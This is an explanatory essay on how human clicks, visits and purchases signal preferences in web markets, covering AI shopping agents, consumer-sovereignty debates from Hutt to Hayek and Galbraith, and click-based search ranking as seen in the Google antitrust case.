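# Human attention as the signal that keeps web markets responsive to people

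## The exchange of free content for human attention

Most web pages are free to read. Publishers, search engines and shops recover the cost of making them when visitors look at advertisements, subscribe or buy things. This behaviour also gives these businesses much of their evidence about what people want. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers now ask what will happen to this arrangement when AI agents, software that carries out tasks on the web for someone, do some of the reading and shopping.

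### One washing machine, bought twice

Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks down and she wants to replace it. She types a few words into a search engine and clicks a sponsored result, but the machine is too wide. She goes back and opens a buying guide on a review site, which she reads for ten minutes while banner advertisements load beside the text. A link in the guide takes her to a shop, where she looks at four machines. She rules out one because of its noise rating and another because customers complain of leaks, then buys the cheaper of the remaining two.

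Now suppose she writes one sentence to an agent: "Buy me a quiet washing machine under £500 that fits a 60 cm gap and can be here by Friday." The agent searches, opens the buying guide and several shops' product pages, compares noise ratings and delivery dates, and buys a machine. Publicly available software can already do this. According to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), someone who gives an assistant her banking details can finish a shopping list without browsing any retail sites.

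The two purchases may well end with the same machine at the same price, but they leave different traces.

| | The owner shops | The agent shops |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Her query, a paid click on the sponsored result, and her choice of the guide from the list | A query from software, or none if the agent finds pages some other way; probably no paid click |
| Reviewer | A visit, ten minutes of reading, advertising income and a commission on the sale | A page request; no commission unless the agent goes through the reviewer's link |
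| Advertiser | A person who saw several advertisements and clicked one | At most an advertisement that loaded with nobody looking |
| Shop | Four machines viewed, three turned down, one order | One order, and perhaps some page requests that reflect the agent's way of searching |

How much advertisers lose depends on how agents behave. In *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (2025), Hasan assumes that agents neither click on advertisements nor respond to visual cues, so an impression (one showing of an advertisement) is worth nothing to the advertiser when only an agent receives it. This is a strong assumption in a theoretical model, since sellers can learn to write for agents as they now write for people. Koen Pauwels, a professor of marketing at Northeastern University, made the milder claim to Marketplace that agents are typically more consistent and rational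 than human shoppers. Even that would be a problem for advertisers who rely on prompting impulses.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, describe the reviewer's loss as total. An agent that reads a page and passes on the substance gives its user something useful, while the publisher gets no impression, click or page view. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because an agent that opens the guide in a browser does send a request to the reviewer's server, and the advertisements may load. But the request is little evidence that a person cared about the page, and no advertiser would knowingly pay for it. Bandara and colleagues also point out that when an agent draws on several guides, the web has no way to record that one supplied 40% of the answer and another 60%, because nobody needed one while people read one page at a time.

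The shop gets its order either way, but it doesn't learn about the three machines that the owner turned down. Yet she told the agent the width of the gap, her price ceiling and her deadline, which is a fuller statement of what she wanted than any of her clicks gave. That statement went to the company that runs the agent, and what happens to it next depends on the company's rules. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), which announces a personal agent that can shop for its user, Meta promises not to share people's conversations with its advertising systems and lets people opt out of having their interactions used to train its models. Those terms protect the user's privacy, but they also mean that washing machine makers and reviewers cannot count on learning from her request what they used to learn from her browsing.

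### Advertising, subscriptions and sales

Sites earn money from people in three ways, and many sites combine them.

Economists call a publisher funded by advertising a two-sided market because it serves both readers and advertisers. The publisher charges readers little or nothing to attract a large audience, then charges advertisers for access to that audience. Hasan describes the business of Google and other large platforms as this kind of exchange, based on the presumption that impressions and clicks come from real people who might buy something. Fortune (2026) likewise lists advertising impressions, page-view statistics and conversion funnels (counts of how many visitors move from each stage of a purchase to the next) as parts of a business model based on the assumption that visitors were human.

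Retailers also sell advertising. A manufacturer can pay a retailer to put its washing machine at the top of the search results on the retailer's site, and Marketplace reports that retailers make much bigger margins on advertising than on goods. Retailers therefore have a reason to want people to browse, whatever they end up buying. Some of this income might continue in another form once agents do the shopping. Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, suggested to Marketplace that advertising to agents could become like an auction, in which sellers bid to be included or to offer the lowest price.

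Subscriptions bring in money directly from readers, usually in return for access to pages behind a paywall. They depend on attention indirectly, because people tend to subscribe to publications they have come across and liked, and subscribers who have stopped reading have little reason to renew. Bandara and colleagues therefore list the subscription paywall with impressions, clicks, page views and time on site as proxies for human attention. Subscriptions are a looser proxy than the others, because someone may keep paying for a newspaper while her agent does the reading. The publisher then keeps the income but can no longer tell which articles she cares about.

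The third source of income is sales. A shop earns a margin on the washing machine, and the reviewer can share in it through an affiliate link, which identifies the reviewer's site and earns it a commission if the reader buys. Katz (2026), in *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?*, reports that publishers that depend on reviews and buying guides get a significant part of their revenue from visits and commissions, and that they risk losing both as assistants help people decide what to buy.

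Bandara and colleagues argue that the web's whole economic structure collapses once people are no longer involved. That is nearly true by definition for advertising, but it is too strong for sales, since a shop that delivers a washing machine earns its margin whether the customer or her AI agent placed the order. The shop could still lose advertising income, the record of what customers looked at, and the chance to sell them something else. TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026) describes brands that welcome visitors sent by AI services but want them to buy on the brands' own sites, so that the brands keep the customer data.

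Retailers have responded differently to AI shopping agents. Amazon blocked Meta's agent in September 2026, after first asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute in a larger fight over who will control the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. Other retail sites have accepted agents (*AI agents are here to help with your online shopping*, Marketplace, 2026).

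Each kind of income usually begins with a visit, and search engines have long supplied many of the visits. A visit that a search engine or an AI assistant sends to another site is a referral. Search engines and publishers have an informal bargain, which Bandara and colleagues summarise as "crawl freely, return traffic". The search engine's software copies a site's pages into an index, and in exchange the search engine sends people to the site. The only formal tool for managing this exchange is the robots.txt standard of 1994, which lets a site tell automated visitors what they may fetch but has no means of enforcement. The standard worked well enough while search engines and publishers both gained from the bargain.

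In the washing-machine example, the reviewer's income depends on the referral to the buying guide. Without it, the owner sees no banner advertisement on the reviewer's page and follows no affiliate link. An assistant that reads the guide and answers in its own words uses the page but may send nobody there, although assistants can also link to sites. Axios' *AI leaves web in the lurch* (2025) reports that some media observers fear a web built around AI will cut off both the money and the attention that lead people to publish. Many people have shared what they know on the web for reputation, without expecting income, and a payment scheme for publishers would not replace the readers they hoped for.

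### Agents, users and the four steps of delegation

An AI agent here means software built on an AI model that carries out a task on the web for someone, such as reading, comparing or buying. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of agents in digital markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, illustrates how agents differ from earlier software with the example of an economist writing a paper. If she uses Google Scholar, the software retrieves articles and she does the reasoning. If she uploads papers to an AI system and asks for a summary, the system works only on what she gave it. An agent such as Google's Deep Research takes a request in ordinary language, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and assembles a report, and she doesn't need to oversee the steps in between.

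Agents also differ from the automated programs that have visited websites for decades. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a typical scraper performs one fixed function that no person could do by hand, such as copying a competitor's entire price list. An agent can also work at that scale, but its developer can limit it to what its user could do and has a right to do.

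That person is the user, whom economists call the "principal". Shahidi and colleagues also use "principal" for companies, which deploy agents too, for example to deal with customers. In the washing-machine example, the user is the owner of the broken machine.

Delegation means handing an agent one or more of four steps:

- reading, which covers the buying guide, the product pages and the customer reviews;
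- comparing, or setting widths, noise ratings, prices and delivery dates side by side;
- choosing one machine;
- paying, which includes placing the order and supplying the payment details.

An agent that takes the third step is a purchasing agent, whether or not it also pays.

According to Shahidi and colleagues, people delegate either because the agent may decide better than they would, or because it may decide about as well, or even somewhat worse, with far less effort from them. The second reason matters for the argument about attention because people may hand over a choice without believing that the agent knows their wishes better than they do.

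Few people hand over all four steps. Andrew Lipsman, an independent commerce analyst, told Marketplace in November 2026 that most consumers who shop with AI use it to discover products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. They delegate reading and comparing, at least in part, but still make the choice and the payment. Lipsman thought this made each visit to a shop's site more valuable, because the people who arrive are ready to buy. Distrust is one reason people hold back. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. OpenAI at first let people complete a purchase inside ChatGPT, then moved towards a checkout that the merchant controls. *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026) describes this change as leaving discovery to the AI and the final step to the shop.

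Meta's agent, Muse, shows how hard it can be to separate the agent's part in a purchase from the user's. A user tells Muse what she needs, and it opens a browser, fills in forms and keeps working after she closes the app. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that she must approve each purchase separately, even if she has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. The payments company Stripe then lets Muse pay with her saved details or, at shops outside Stripe's network, with a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Muse reads, compares and pays, while the agent that proposes and the user who approves share the choice. Her share depends on how closely she checks the proposal. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes in the wrong size, which can still have the correct price. A user who approves a washing machine without having seen another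 has consented to the purchase, but she has revealed much less about her preferences than a shopper who turned three machines down.

Which traces disappear depends on which steps people delegate. If the owner reads and compares for herself and the agent only handles the payment, the reviewer, the advertiser and the shop still get nearly everything they got before. If the agent reads for her, the reviewer may lose income even though the owner still makes the final choice. If the agent also compares and chooses, the order shows the shop her preferences only to the extent that the agent has understood and followed them.

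Delegating to an agent may still benefit the user. Platforms design much of the present web to capture and steer attention, and Pattison and colleagues argue that a well-aligned agent could instead organise what people see around goals they endorse on reflection. An agent that reads every review and ignores every banner may find its user a better washing machine. But the shops, reviewers and manufacturers that the agent relies on have so far depended on human visitors. Writers on gradual disempowerment argue that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state, and they see a general danger in the loss of such dependence. This raises the questions of whether web markets serve people because they need human attention, and what will replace that need if agents come to supply the clicks and choices.

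## Consumer sovereignty and its critics

Long before the web, economists argued that markets serve people because producers depend on people's choices. This idea, usually called consumer sovereignty, holds that consumers' choices both do and should determine what producers make.

William Hutt, a London-born economist who spent most of his career at the University of Cape Town, popularised the term "consumer sovereignty" in his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). His definition concerns politics more than shopping. A consumer is sovereign when, as a citizen, he "has not delegated to political institutions for authoritarian use" the power he holds through buying or refusing to buy (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay, *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*). Readers at the time found this obscure, and the reviewer for *The Economic Journal* admitted to not understanding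 the term.

Hutt worried about delegation in planned economies, where the state decides what to produce and can enforce its decision. But someone who asks a friend, a doctor or an AI agent to choose for her can take the decision back. In *Consumer Sovereignty*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s, Jerome Rothenberg counts a patient as sovereign even though her doctor makes every important decision about the treatment, because the doctor's task is to serve her best interests. This depends on the doctor actually pursuing that goal. Patients can rarely check, which is one reason governments license doctors.

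Consumer sovereignty can be a description or a standard, and Hutt's chapter contains both. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) reprints the line "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys", which describes who directs whom. On the same blog, DBx's *Quotation of the Day* (2019) quotes another line from the same page, which sets the standard that the productive system's achievements can be measured only by how far they respond to consumers' will. Someone can accept the description and reject the standard, for instance by agreeing that tobacco companies respond to demand but wishing they didn't.

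Economists usually defend consumer sovereignty by saying that people are the best judges of their own welfare. Hutt relied on this argument much less than his successors did. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. Hutt thought much popular taste was appalling but believed that liberals had to tolerate it.

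The later argument, which treats markets as a way of giving people what is good for them, needs three premises:

1. People know what is good for them.
2. Their purchases reveal it.
3. Producers follow purchases.

Together these steps imply that producers will make what is good for people. Rothenberg sets out similar steps and warns against treating them as part of the principle of consumer sovereignty itself. A government could satisfy that principle without a market by using questionnaires to find out what people want and then supplying it. It could also set its own production goals and let people choose freely among the products, which would give them choice but not sovereignty.

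### Do people know what is good for them?

Behavioural economists have much evidence that people choose inconsistently, especially when costs and benefits fall at different times, as in saving for old age, or when outcomes are uncertain, as in investing. Someone who prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow may also prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she wants the £100 instead. It is hard to say which of her choices shows what is good for her.

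Rothenberg makes the related point that a person's wants can conflict. An addict may give in to a craving even though she knows it works against nearly everything else she wants, and Rothenberg suspects that milder conflicts of this kind are common. People also lack information, which matters little when a product is cheap, easy to judge and bought often, because a disappointed buyer can switch next time. It matters much more for a house or a dangerous operation, where the first mistake may be a disaster. A washing machine falls in between, because few people buy enough of them to learn from experience.

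Some economists conclude that governments should supply or subsidise merit goods, a term Richard Musgrave introduced in the 1950s for goods that people left to themselves would choose too little of. Pension saving is a common example. Many of these goods also benefit other people, and this separate reason for funding them is easily confused with the merit-good argument. A government can pay for schools because educated citizens are useful to their neighbours, without claiming that parents misjudge their children's interests. Rothenberg read most American social policy this way. He thought the United States government did almost nothing purely to protect people from their own confusions, and that the laws that came closest, such as censorship and the ban on narcotics, were controversial for that reason.

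Evidence that people make mistakes does not show that anyone else would choose better for them. The economist Joel Waldfogel tested this by asking people during a holiday season how much they valued things they had bought for themselves and things they had received as gifts. They valued their own purchases about 18% more per dollar spent, even though the givers were friends and relatives. Jesse Cunha compared a food programme and a cash programme for poor Mexican villages and found no sign that the cash led people to buy unhealthy things. Both results support a modest version of the premise, that people are fallible but usually know their own wants better than anyone choosing for them would. Neither result is much evidence about rare and complicated purchases, where an expert may well know better.

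### What a purchase reveals

Economists infer what a person wants from what she chooses, and call the result her revealed preference. But if she buys the cheaper of two washing machines, her order shows at most that she preferred it, at that price, to the other things she knew about and could afford. She might have paid more for a machine that was easy to repair, but if no shop offered one, the manufacturer sees only another sale of the machine she settled for.

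Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, gives an example of how sales can fail to show what buyers prefer. Some shoppers will buy only apples, while others prefer bananas but will take apples if there is nothing else. In a town where the shops sell only apples, both groups buy apples, and the difference between them doesn't appear in the sales figures until someone opens a banana shop.

Purchases also don't reflect the wishes of people outside the sale. A man who buys a cheap, noisy washing machine may have judged his own interests perfectly, but his downstairs neighbour's wishes had no effect on his purchase. Economists call the consequences for people like the neighbour external effects. Rothenberg argues that these effects count against a choice even by the standard of consumer sovereignty, which covers the wants of the whole population. If three actions would suit a person equally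 well, but one harms other people, one helps them and one does neither, only the helpful one is right. Governments deal with the larger cases by banning the harm or subsidising the benefit, as with quarantine and vaccination.

These problems limit what a seller can learn from one order, though competition partly makes up for this. A rival who suspects that people want repairable machines can make one and see whether it sells. Competition doesn't help the neighbour in the same way, because the neighbour has nothing to buy. Clicks are even harder to interpret than orders, since they require no payment and little effort, and studies of social media use suggest that people often click on things they are not glad to have seen.

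### Do producers follow wants or create them?

The premise that producers follow purchases has the most obvious support. In *Human Action*, Mises compares the market to a ship with the consumer as captain. A business that ignores consumers' orders, which it receives through prices, loses money and eventually goes bankrupt, and someone who did better takes its place.

John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, accepted that firms sell what people want to buy, but asked where those wants came from. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines demons that attack a man every morning and make him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. There is every reason to find him the shirts unless he bred the demons himself and each shirt stirs them up further, in which case he might do better to have fewer demons.

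Galbraith thought that production in rich societies creates the wants it satisfies, and he described two ways this happens. It happens passively when a neighbour buys a new car and others come to want one. It happens deliberately when companies pay for advertising, whose central function, in his view, is to create desires. A hungry man doesn't need to be told that he wants food, and Galbraith inferred that wants which depend on advertising cannot be very urgent. Economists therefore cannot assume, he argued, that higher production makes people better off. People may be only as well off as before, with more wants and more goods to satisfy them. He called this reliance of wants on the process that satisfies them the dependence effect.

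He objected to using consumer demand to justify production, not to frivolous wants as such. He wrote that there is an admirable case for satisfying wants with bizarre or even immoral origins, so long as the process of satisfying them did not create them.

In his 1961 reply, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek grants that production gives rise to wants but denies that this makes them unimportant. Apart from food, shelter and sex, he says, people learn nearly all their wants by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels. If wants created by production were unimportant, literature, music and painting would be worth very little, and so would a school's effort to give children a taste for poetry.

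Hayek then questions the claim that producers "create" wants. He agrees that the goods on display and the example of other people shape what a person wants, but argues that this doesn't let a particular company decide what a particular customer will want. Every company tries to, but so do its rivals, and the customer still chooses among all their offers. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine wants.

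Hayek's example of literature refutes the general claim that wants are not urgent unless they are "original with" the person who has them. A reader who has learned to love Jane Austen has gained something, even though the books came before the desire. Galbraith's demons describe a different situation, in which satisfying a want leaves a person where she started. This is plausible for goods that people buy to keep up with others, because each purchase raises the level that everyone else has to reach. Hayek thought economists exaggerated the importance of such goods, but neither he nor Galbraith offered a measurement. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how much spending goes to these goods rather than to goods that, like novels, leave people better off.

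Hayek's answer on advertising is weaker, because he says competition prevents producers from determining wants but gives no evidence beyond the fact that consumers have alternatives. Competition between two detergent brands may stop either company from controlling its customers, but their combined advertising may still persuade people to buy more detergent. Economists have looked for this effect by asking whether advertising drives total consumption or follows it. Richard Schmalensee's 1972 work suggested that consumption drives advertising, which counts against Galbraith, but Jung and Seldon found partial support for him in 1995.

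Philosophers have asked instead when a want prompted by advertising counts as a person's own. Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, considers exaggerated claims, subliminal messages and other techniques, and concludes that advertising does not inherently or frequently violate people's autonomy. Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replies that persuasive advertising does override autonomy, because it works on people without their knowledge and so removes the possibility of a decision. Crisp's view draws a distinction that Hayek's argument does not cover: a taste for poetry learned at school and a craving produced by a hidden technique both come from outside, but people acquire them in different ways.

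His concession may also matter more now than it did in 1961. An advertiser then had to show everyone the same billboard, while an online advertiser can choose a message for one person based on what she has read and bought. Chirat (2024), in *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society*, argues that this behavioural advertising strengthens the dependence effect. It brings companies closer to the deliberate influence over particular consumers that Hayek thought impossible, although aiming a message at someone is still far from determining what she wants.

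### Whose demand counts

Even if all three premises held, the market would give more weight to the wants of people who spend more. Defenders of consumer sovereignty have often compared buying to voting. Desmarais-Tremblay traces the comparison to Frank Fetter, an American economist who wrote in 1905 that the market is a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote". By this comparison, a household that spends ten times as much as another has ten times as many votes.

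Hutt knew that unequal wealth was a problem for his comparison of the market with the ballot box. He believed that each person's preferences ought to have an equal influence on production, yet when he drafted the comparison in a 1932 letter, he set aside "the complication of unequal distribution of wealth". He argued that producers would serve poor people's tastes well, sometimes better than those of the rich, because poor people are numerous and the goods they buy often become cheaper to make in large quantities. Late in life he also applied the comparison in reverse, from markets to elections. Although he had publicly criticised apartheid, he proposed that a more democratic South Africa weight votes by income or taxes paid, to counter the effects of giving black citizens the vote.

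Mises argued that consumers make "poor people rich and rich people poor" through what they buy, so fortunes result from earlier consumer choices. This may explain how a successful shopkeeper became wealthy, but not why her heirs should have more say over what producers make. It also gives no extra weight to someone who is poor because she is ill. Spending measures how much different people want things only when they have similar amounts to spend.

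Hutt's argument about large quantities also has an awkward consequence. If goods become cheaper as more people buy them, people with common tastes have an advantage over people with rare ones, whatever their incomes. Waldfogel gives the example of someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food. A restaurant must pay its fixed costs however many people eat there, so she will find an Afghan restaurant only if enough other people in Fargo want one too.

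New customers can even make existing ones worse off. In the apples and bananas example, say a shop needs ten customers to survive. Five people will eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so the town can support an apple shop. Then five people arrive who will eat only bananas. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, so the apple shop is left with five and closes, and those five get nothing. Waldfogel compares this to the tyranny of the majority, which economists had usually regarded as a fault of politics that markets avoid.

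He looked for the pattern in 1997 data from 246 American radio markets. Black and white listeners had very different tastes in programming. Markets with larger black populations had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of black people in them listened to the radio. A larger white population did not help black listeners and may have slightly reduced their choice.

A station that reaches fewer people for the same money does less good, so a smaller group having fewer stations is not in itself evidence of unfairness. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) uses an example to show where bias could come in. A majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500 each want only products made for their own group. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second another eighth, the third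 another sixteenth, and so on. Each product costs 100 to supply and sells for 1, and products for the same group share its customers equally.

| Products aimed at the group | Customers added by the latest product, majority | Income per product, majority | Customers added by the latest product, minority | Income per product, minority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 125 | 188 | 63 | 94 |
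| 3 | 63 | 146 | 31 | 73 |
| 4 | 31 | 117 | 16 | 59 |
| 5 | 16 | 97 | 8 | 48 |

Companies enter as long as each product earns at least 100, so the majority gets four products and the minority gets one. The majority's fourth product brings in only 31 new customers and takes the rest from its rivals. A second product for the minority would cost the same and bring in about 63 new customers, but it would earn only 94, so nobody supplies it. A planner who cared equally about both groups would supply it instead of the majority's fourth product.

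Berry and colleagues then estimated that a planner would choose the mix of radio stations American cities had in 2005 only if the planner cared two to three times as much about white listeners as about black listeners, and one and a half to two times as much about non-Hispanic as about Hispanic listeners. Fixed costs and differences in taste are enough to produce this disparity, even if no station owner is prejudiced.

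The web should reduce this problem. Waldfogel expected the internet to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because a site can draw an audience from everywhere and a page about an obscure hobby costs little to publish. But other kinds of content still have high fixed costs. Testing thirty washing machines in a laboratory costs the same whether a thousand people read the results or a million, so readers of a small language may not get such tests.

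### When readers are not the customers

In the cases so far, the person who wants the product has also paid for it. On a site funded by advertising, readers want the articles and advertisers pay for them. Rothenberg noticed the same separation in television. The sponsor cares whether a viewer buys its product, even if she thinks of watching a programme as voting for it. Her viewing affects what gets made only because sponsors believe that people who watch are more likely to buy, and Rothenberg called this connection "precarious and variable".

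Viewers of that period often watched programmes sponsored by a single company. A web publisher usually sells space to many advertisers, who pay for impressions or clicks, so a visit can earn it money even if the visitor buys nothing. Readers therefore have more influence than Rothenberg's viewer, but their influence still depends on how much advertisers think their attention is worth. Rich and poor readers pay the same price for the articles, which removes one kind of inequality, but another remains because advertisers will pay more to reach people who are likely to spend more.

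Advertising income is also a poor measure of how much readers value what they read. In the American radio markets that Berry and colleagues studied, advertisers paid on average about $650 a year for each person listening at a typical moment. A listener who loved a programme and one who had merely left the radio on counted equally towards the audience advertisers were buying. Siegelman and Waldfogel (2001), in *Race and radio*, therefore expect stations to leave out some programmes that are worth more to listeners than they cost, because advertising would not cover the cost. They think this is most likely to affect small minorities.

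Advertising can also pay for too much media. Berry and Waldfogel had earlier estimated that the United States had three times as many radio stations in 1993 as would have been best if radio's only purpose were to produce advertising. The extra stations might still have been worthwhile if listeners valued them enough, but listeners paid nothing, so no price showed whether they did. The publisher of a free buying guide has the same problem. A reader who would gladly have paid £5 for the guide brings in the same income as one who found it useless if both see the same advertisements, so the publisher needs other evidence to tell them apart.

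## How clicks, visits and purchases tell producers what people want

Besides its advertising income, the publisher of a free buying guide can check how long readers stayed, whether they followed a link to a shop and whether they came back. Each of these is a feedback signal, a trace of behaviour that shows producers what to make more of or earns them money for making it.

A signal's information role is to show what people prefer, and its incentive role is to reward those who supply what they prefer. A purchase does both at once, so the two are easy to confuse. A shop that sells forty quiet washing machines in a week learns that people want quiet machines and earns a margin on each sale. But either role can exist alone. A customer survey gives the shop information without a sale, while a newspaper subscription that goes unread brings in money but almost no information.

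### Prices and attention

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an argument against central planning, gives the best-known account of the information role. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and people have ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". No planning board could collect all of this, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived.

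Prices make it unnecessary to collect this information. In Hayek's example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know which event raised the price, and they don't need to. Hayek compares producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

Hayek writes mostly about information, but he also says briefly that a solution has to "provide inducements" so that people do desirable things without being told to. The higher price gives manufacturers a reason to use less tin. If a government announced that tin was scarce but held its price down, manufacturers would know about the scarcity, but only the public-spirited ones would use less.

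When someone pays £400 for a washing machine, she gives up £400 worth of other things, and the manufacturer can compare that sum with the cost of motors and steel. A visitor to a free web page pays no money, but she does give up some of her attention. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015). He reasoned that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The more information there is, the more it matters how they divide their attention among its sources.

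On this view, the ten minutes a reader spends on a buying guide are like money, because the reader could have spent them on something else. But time is harder to interpret than money. The publisher's records show the same ten minutes for a nurse between shifts, who may be making a real sacrifice, and for someone waiting for a train, who may be passing the time pleasantly.

### What each signal costs the person

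Signals differ in how much people give up to send them, and so in how much a producer can infer from them.

| Signal | What it costs the person | What it suggests | What it leaves out | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | A second or two | The title looked more promising than others she noticed | Whether the page was any good | Usually nothing by itself, unless an advertiser pays for it |
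| Visit | Seconds to many minutes | The page was worth some of her time, if she stayed | Whether she stayed from interest or because she couldn't find the answer | Advertising income |
| Subscription | A regular fee | She expects the whole publication to be worth the fee | Which articles she values | The fee, whether or not she reads |
| Purchase | The price, and the effort of choosing | She preferred the product, at that price, to the others she knew about | Why she chose it, and what she would have bought if it existed | A margin for the shop, perhaps a commission for the reviewer |

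Signals that take people more time or money to give are better evidence of what they want, but there are fewer of them. If 1,000 people see a link to the guide, 100 might click it and two might buy a machine. A search engine that relied on purchases would have very little evidence about most pages, many of which have nothing to sell. Clicks are weak evidence, but they arrive quickly and in huge numbers, so engineers have put a lot of work into deciding what a click means.

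### Learning a ranking from clicks

To train a search engine on examples of good and bad results, engineers typically asked experts to judge which pages were relevant to which queries. This was slow and expensive. In *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data*, Joachims (2002) proposed using the search engine's own log instead. Each log entry contains the query, the ranking the user saw and the results she clicked.

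Click counts alone are an unreliable measure of what people want, because people tend to choose an item for where it appears, whatever its quality, a tendency called position bias. The top result, for example, gets many clicks just by being at the top.

Joachims's method treats clicks as comparisons. Suppose someone searches for "quiet washing machine" and clicks the first and fourth results. People mostly read down from the top, so she probably saw the second and third results and passed over them. Her clicks suggest that she prefers the fourth result to both of those. We can't conclude anything about the first result, because she had no results above it to pass over, or about the fifth, because she may not have looked that far.

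The next step is to find a scoring rule that agrees with as many of these comparisons as possible. The rule gives each page a score by adding up features of the page and the query, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + ...

Training adjusts the weights so that the preferred page has the higher score in as many pairs as possible. Joachims measured the agreement between two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's τ. It is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four pages make six pairs, so if two rankings of four pages disagree about one pair, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Complete agreement gives 1.

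Cunningham's (2017) presentation on the method describes an offline test with 112 queries. Joachims collected them over a month through a tool that passed them to Google and MSN Search. Most of the features were based on a page's position in existing rankings. In another experiment, Joachims adapted the search tool to a particular group of users, and it gave them better results than Google after a couple of hundred training examples. This is good evidence that clicks contain usable information about what people want, but much weaker evidence about search in general, because Google wasn't trying to suit that one group.

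Another limitation is that every comparison places a lower result above a higher one, so reversing the whole ranking would satisfy them all. To find out whether the top result belongs there, engineers need to estimate how often people look at each position.

Suppose page A appears at rank 1 in 1,000 searches and gets 300 clicks, while page B appears at rank 3 in the same searches and gets 120. A looks far more popular. But suppose everyone looks at rank 1 and only 30% of people look at rank 3. Dividing the clicks by the number of people who looked gives a fairer comparison:

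- Page A: 300 / (1,000 × 1.0) = 30%
- Page B: 120 / (1,000 × 0.3) = 40%

People who see B are more likely to click it, so B should move up.

The answer depends heavily on the 30% figure. If half of the searchers had looked at rank 3, B's corrected rate would be 24% and A would keep its place. If 40% had looked, the two pages would tie. A search engine can estimate the figure by showing the same page at different ranks. If A gets 300 clicks per 1,000 showings at rank 1, but only 90 when shown at rank 3 to a random selection of people, then people notice rank 3 about 30% as often as rank 1. This assumes that position affects only whether people look. Some may see both results and choose the first because they trust the search engine's order, which would make the correction too small or too large depending on how far that trust extends. The estimate also assumes that people made the clicks,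 which becomes less safe as agents make more of them.

### What the Google case revealed

Search companies rarely explain how they use clicks, but Google had to do so in court during an American antitrust case. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. His opinion on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), describes the data in some detail.

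Google records which link a person clicks, how long she hovers over it, and whether and how quickly she comes back to the results. A quick return suggests the page disappointed her, which the click alone would not show. A system called Navboost aggregates this information for ordinary web results, and a Google witness described it as "just a giant table". A larger log called Glue covers everything else on the results page, such as maps and images, and includes the person's location, language and type of device.

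Hayek argued in 1945 that statistics could never convey local knowledge to a central authority, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. This objection applies less to Google's log, which keeps many of those details. But the log records only what people searched for and what they did with the results, not what they would have given up to get something better.

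The amount of data matters too. Google trained Navboost on 13 months of user data, as much as Microsoft's search engine Bing would receive in more than 17 years. More users produce more clicks, which improve the results, which attract more users. The court found that Google's contracts had helped it build this advantage by keeping searches away from rivals. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that access to Google's data could speed up DuckDuckGo's work on its own index by years.

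The case also included an example of attention acting as an incentive. Witnesses testified that local businesses have more reason to send their opening hours to Google than to its rivals, because Google has the most users and is most likely to send them customers. Google therefore gets information that users' clicks don't contain. The court considered the connection between this data and Google's illegal conduct too remote to make Google share it.

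Some evidence suggests that search engines need fewer clicks than they once did. Google trained a newer ranking model, RankEmbed, on a hundredth of the data that earlier models used, and it produced better results. It was especially helpful with unusual queries, for which past clicks are little help. But RankEmbed still learned from search logs, together with scores from people whom Google pays to judge results. Those scores provide information but no direct incentive, since a publisher earns nothing when a rater likes its page. Google also considered using click data in the first and largest stage of training its Gemini language models, but decided that the benefit was too small to justify it. It did later use some search data to adapt a model for the AI answers on its results page, although the plaintiffs never established what kind of data it used or how much the data mattered.

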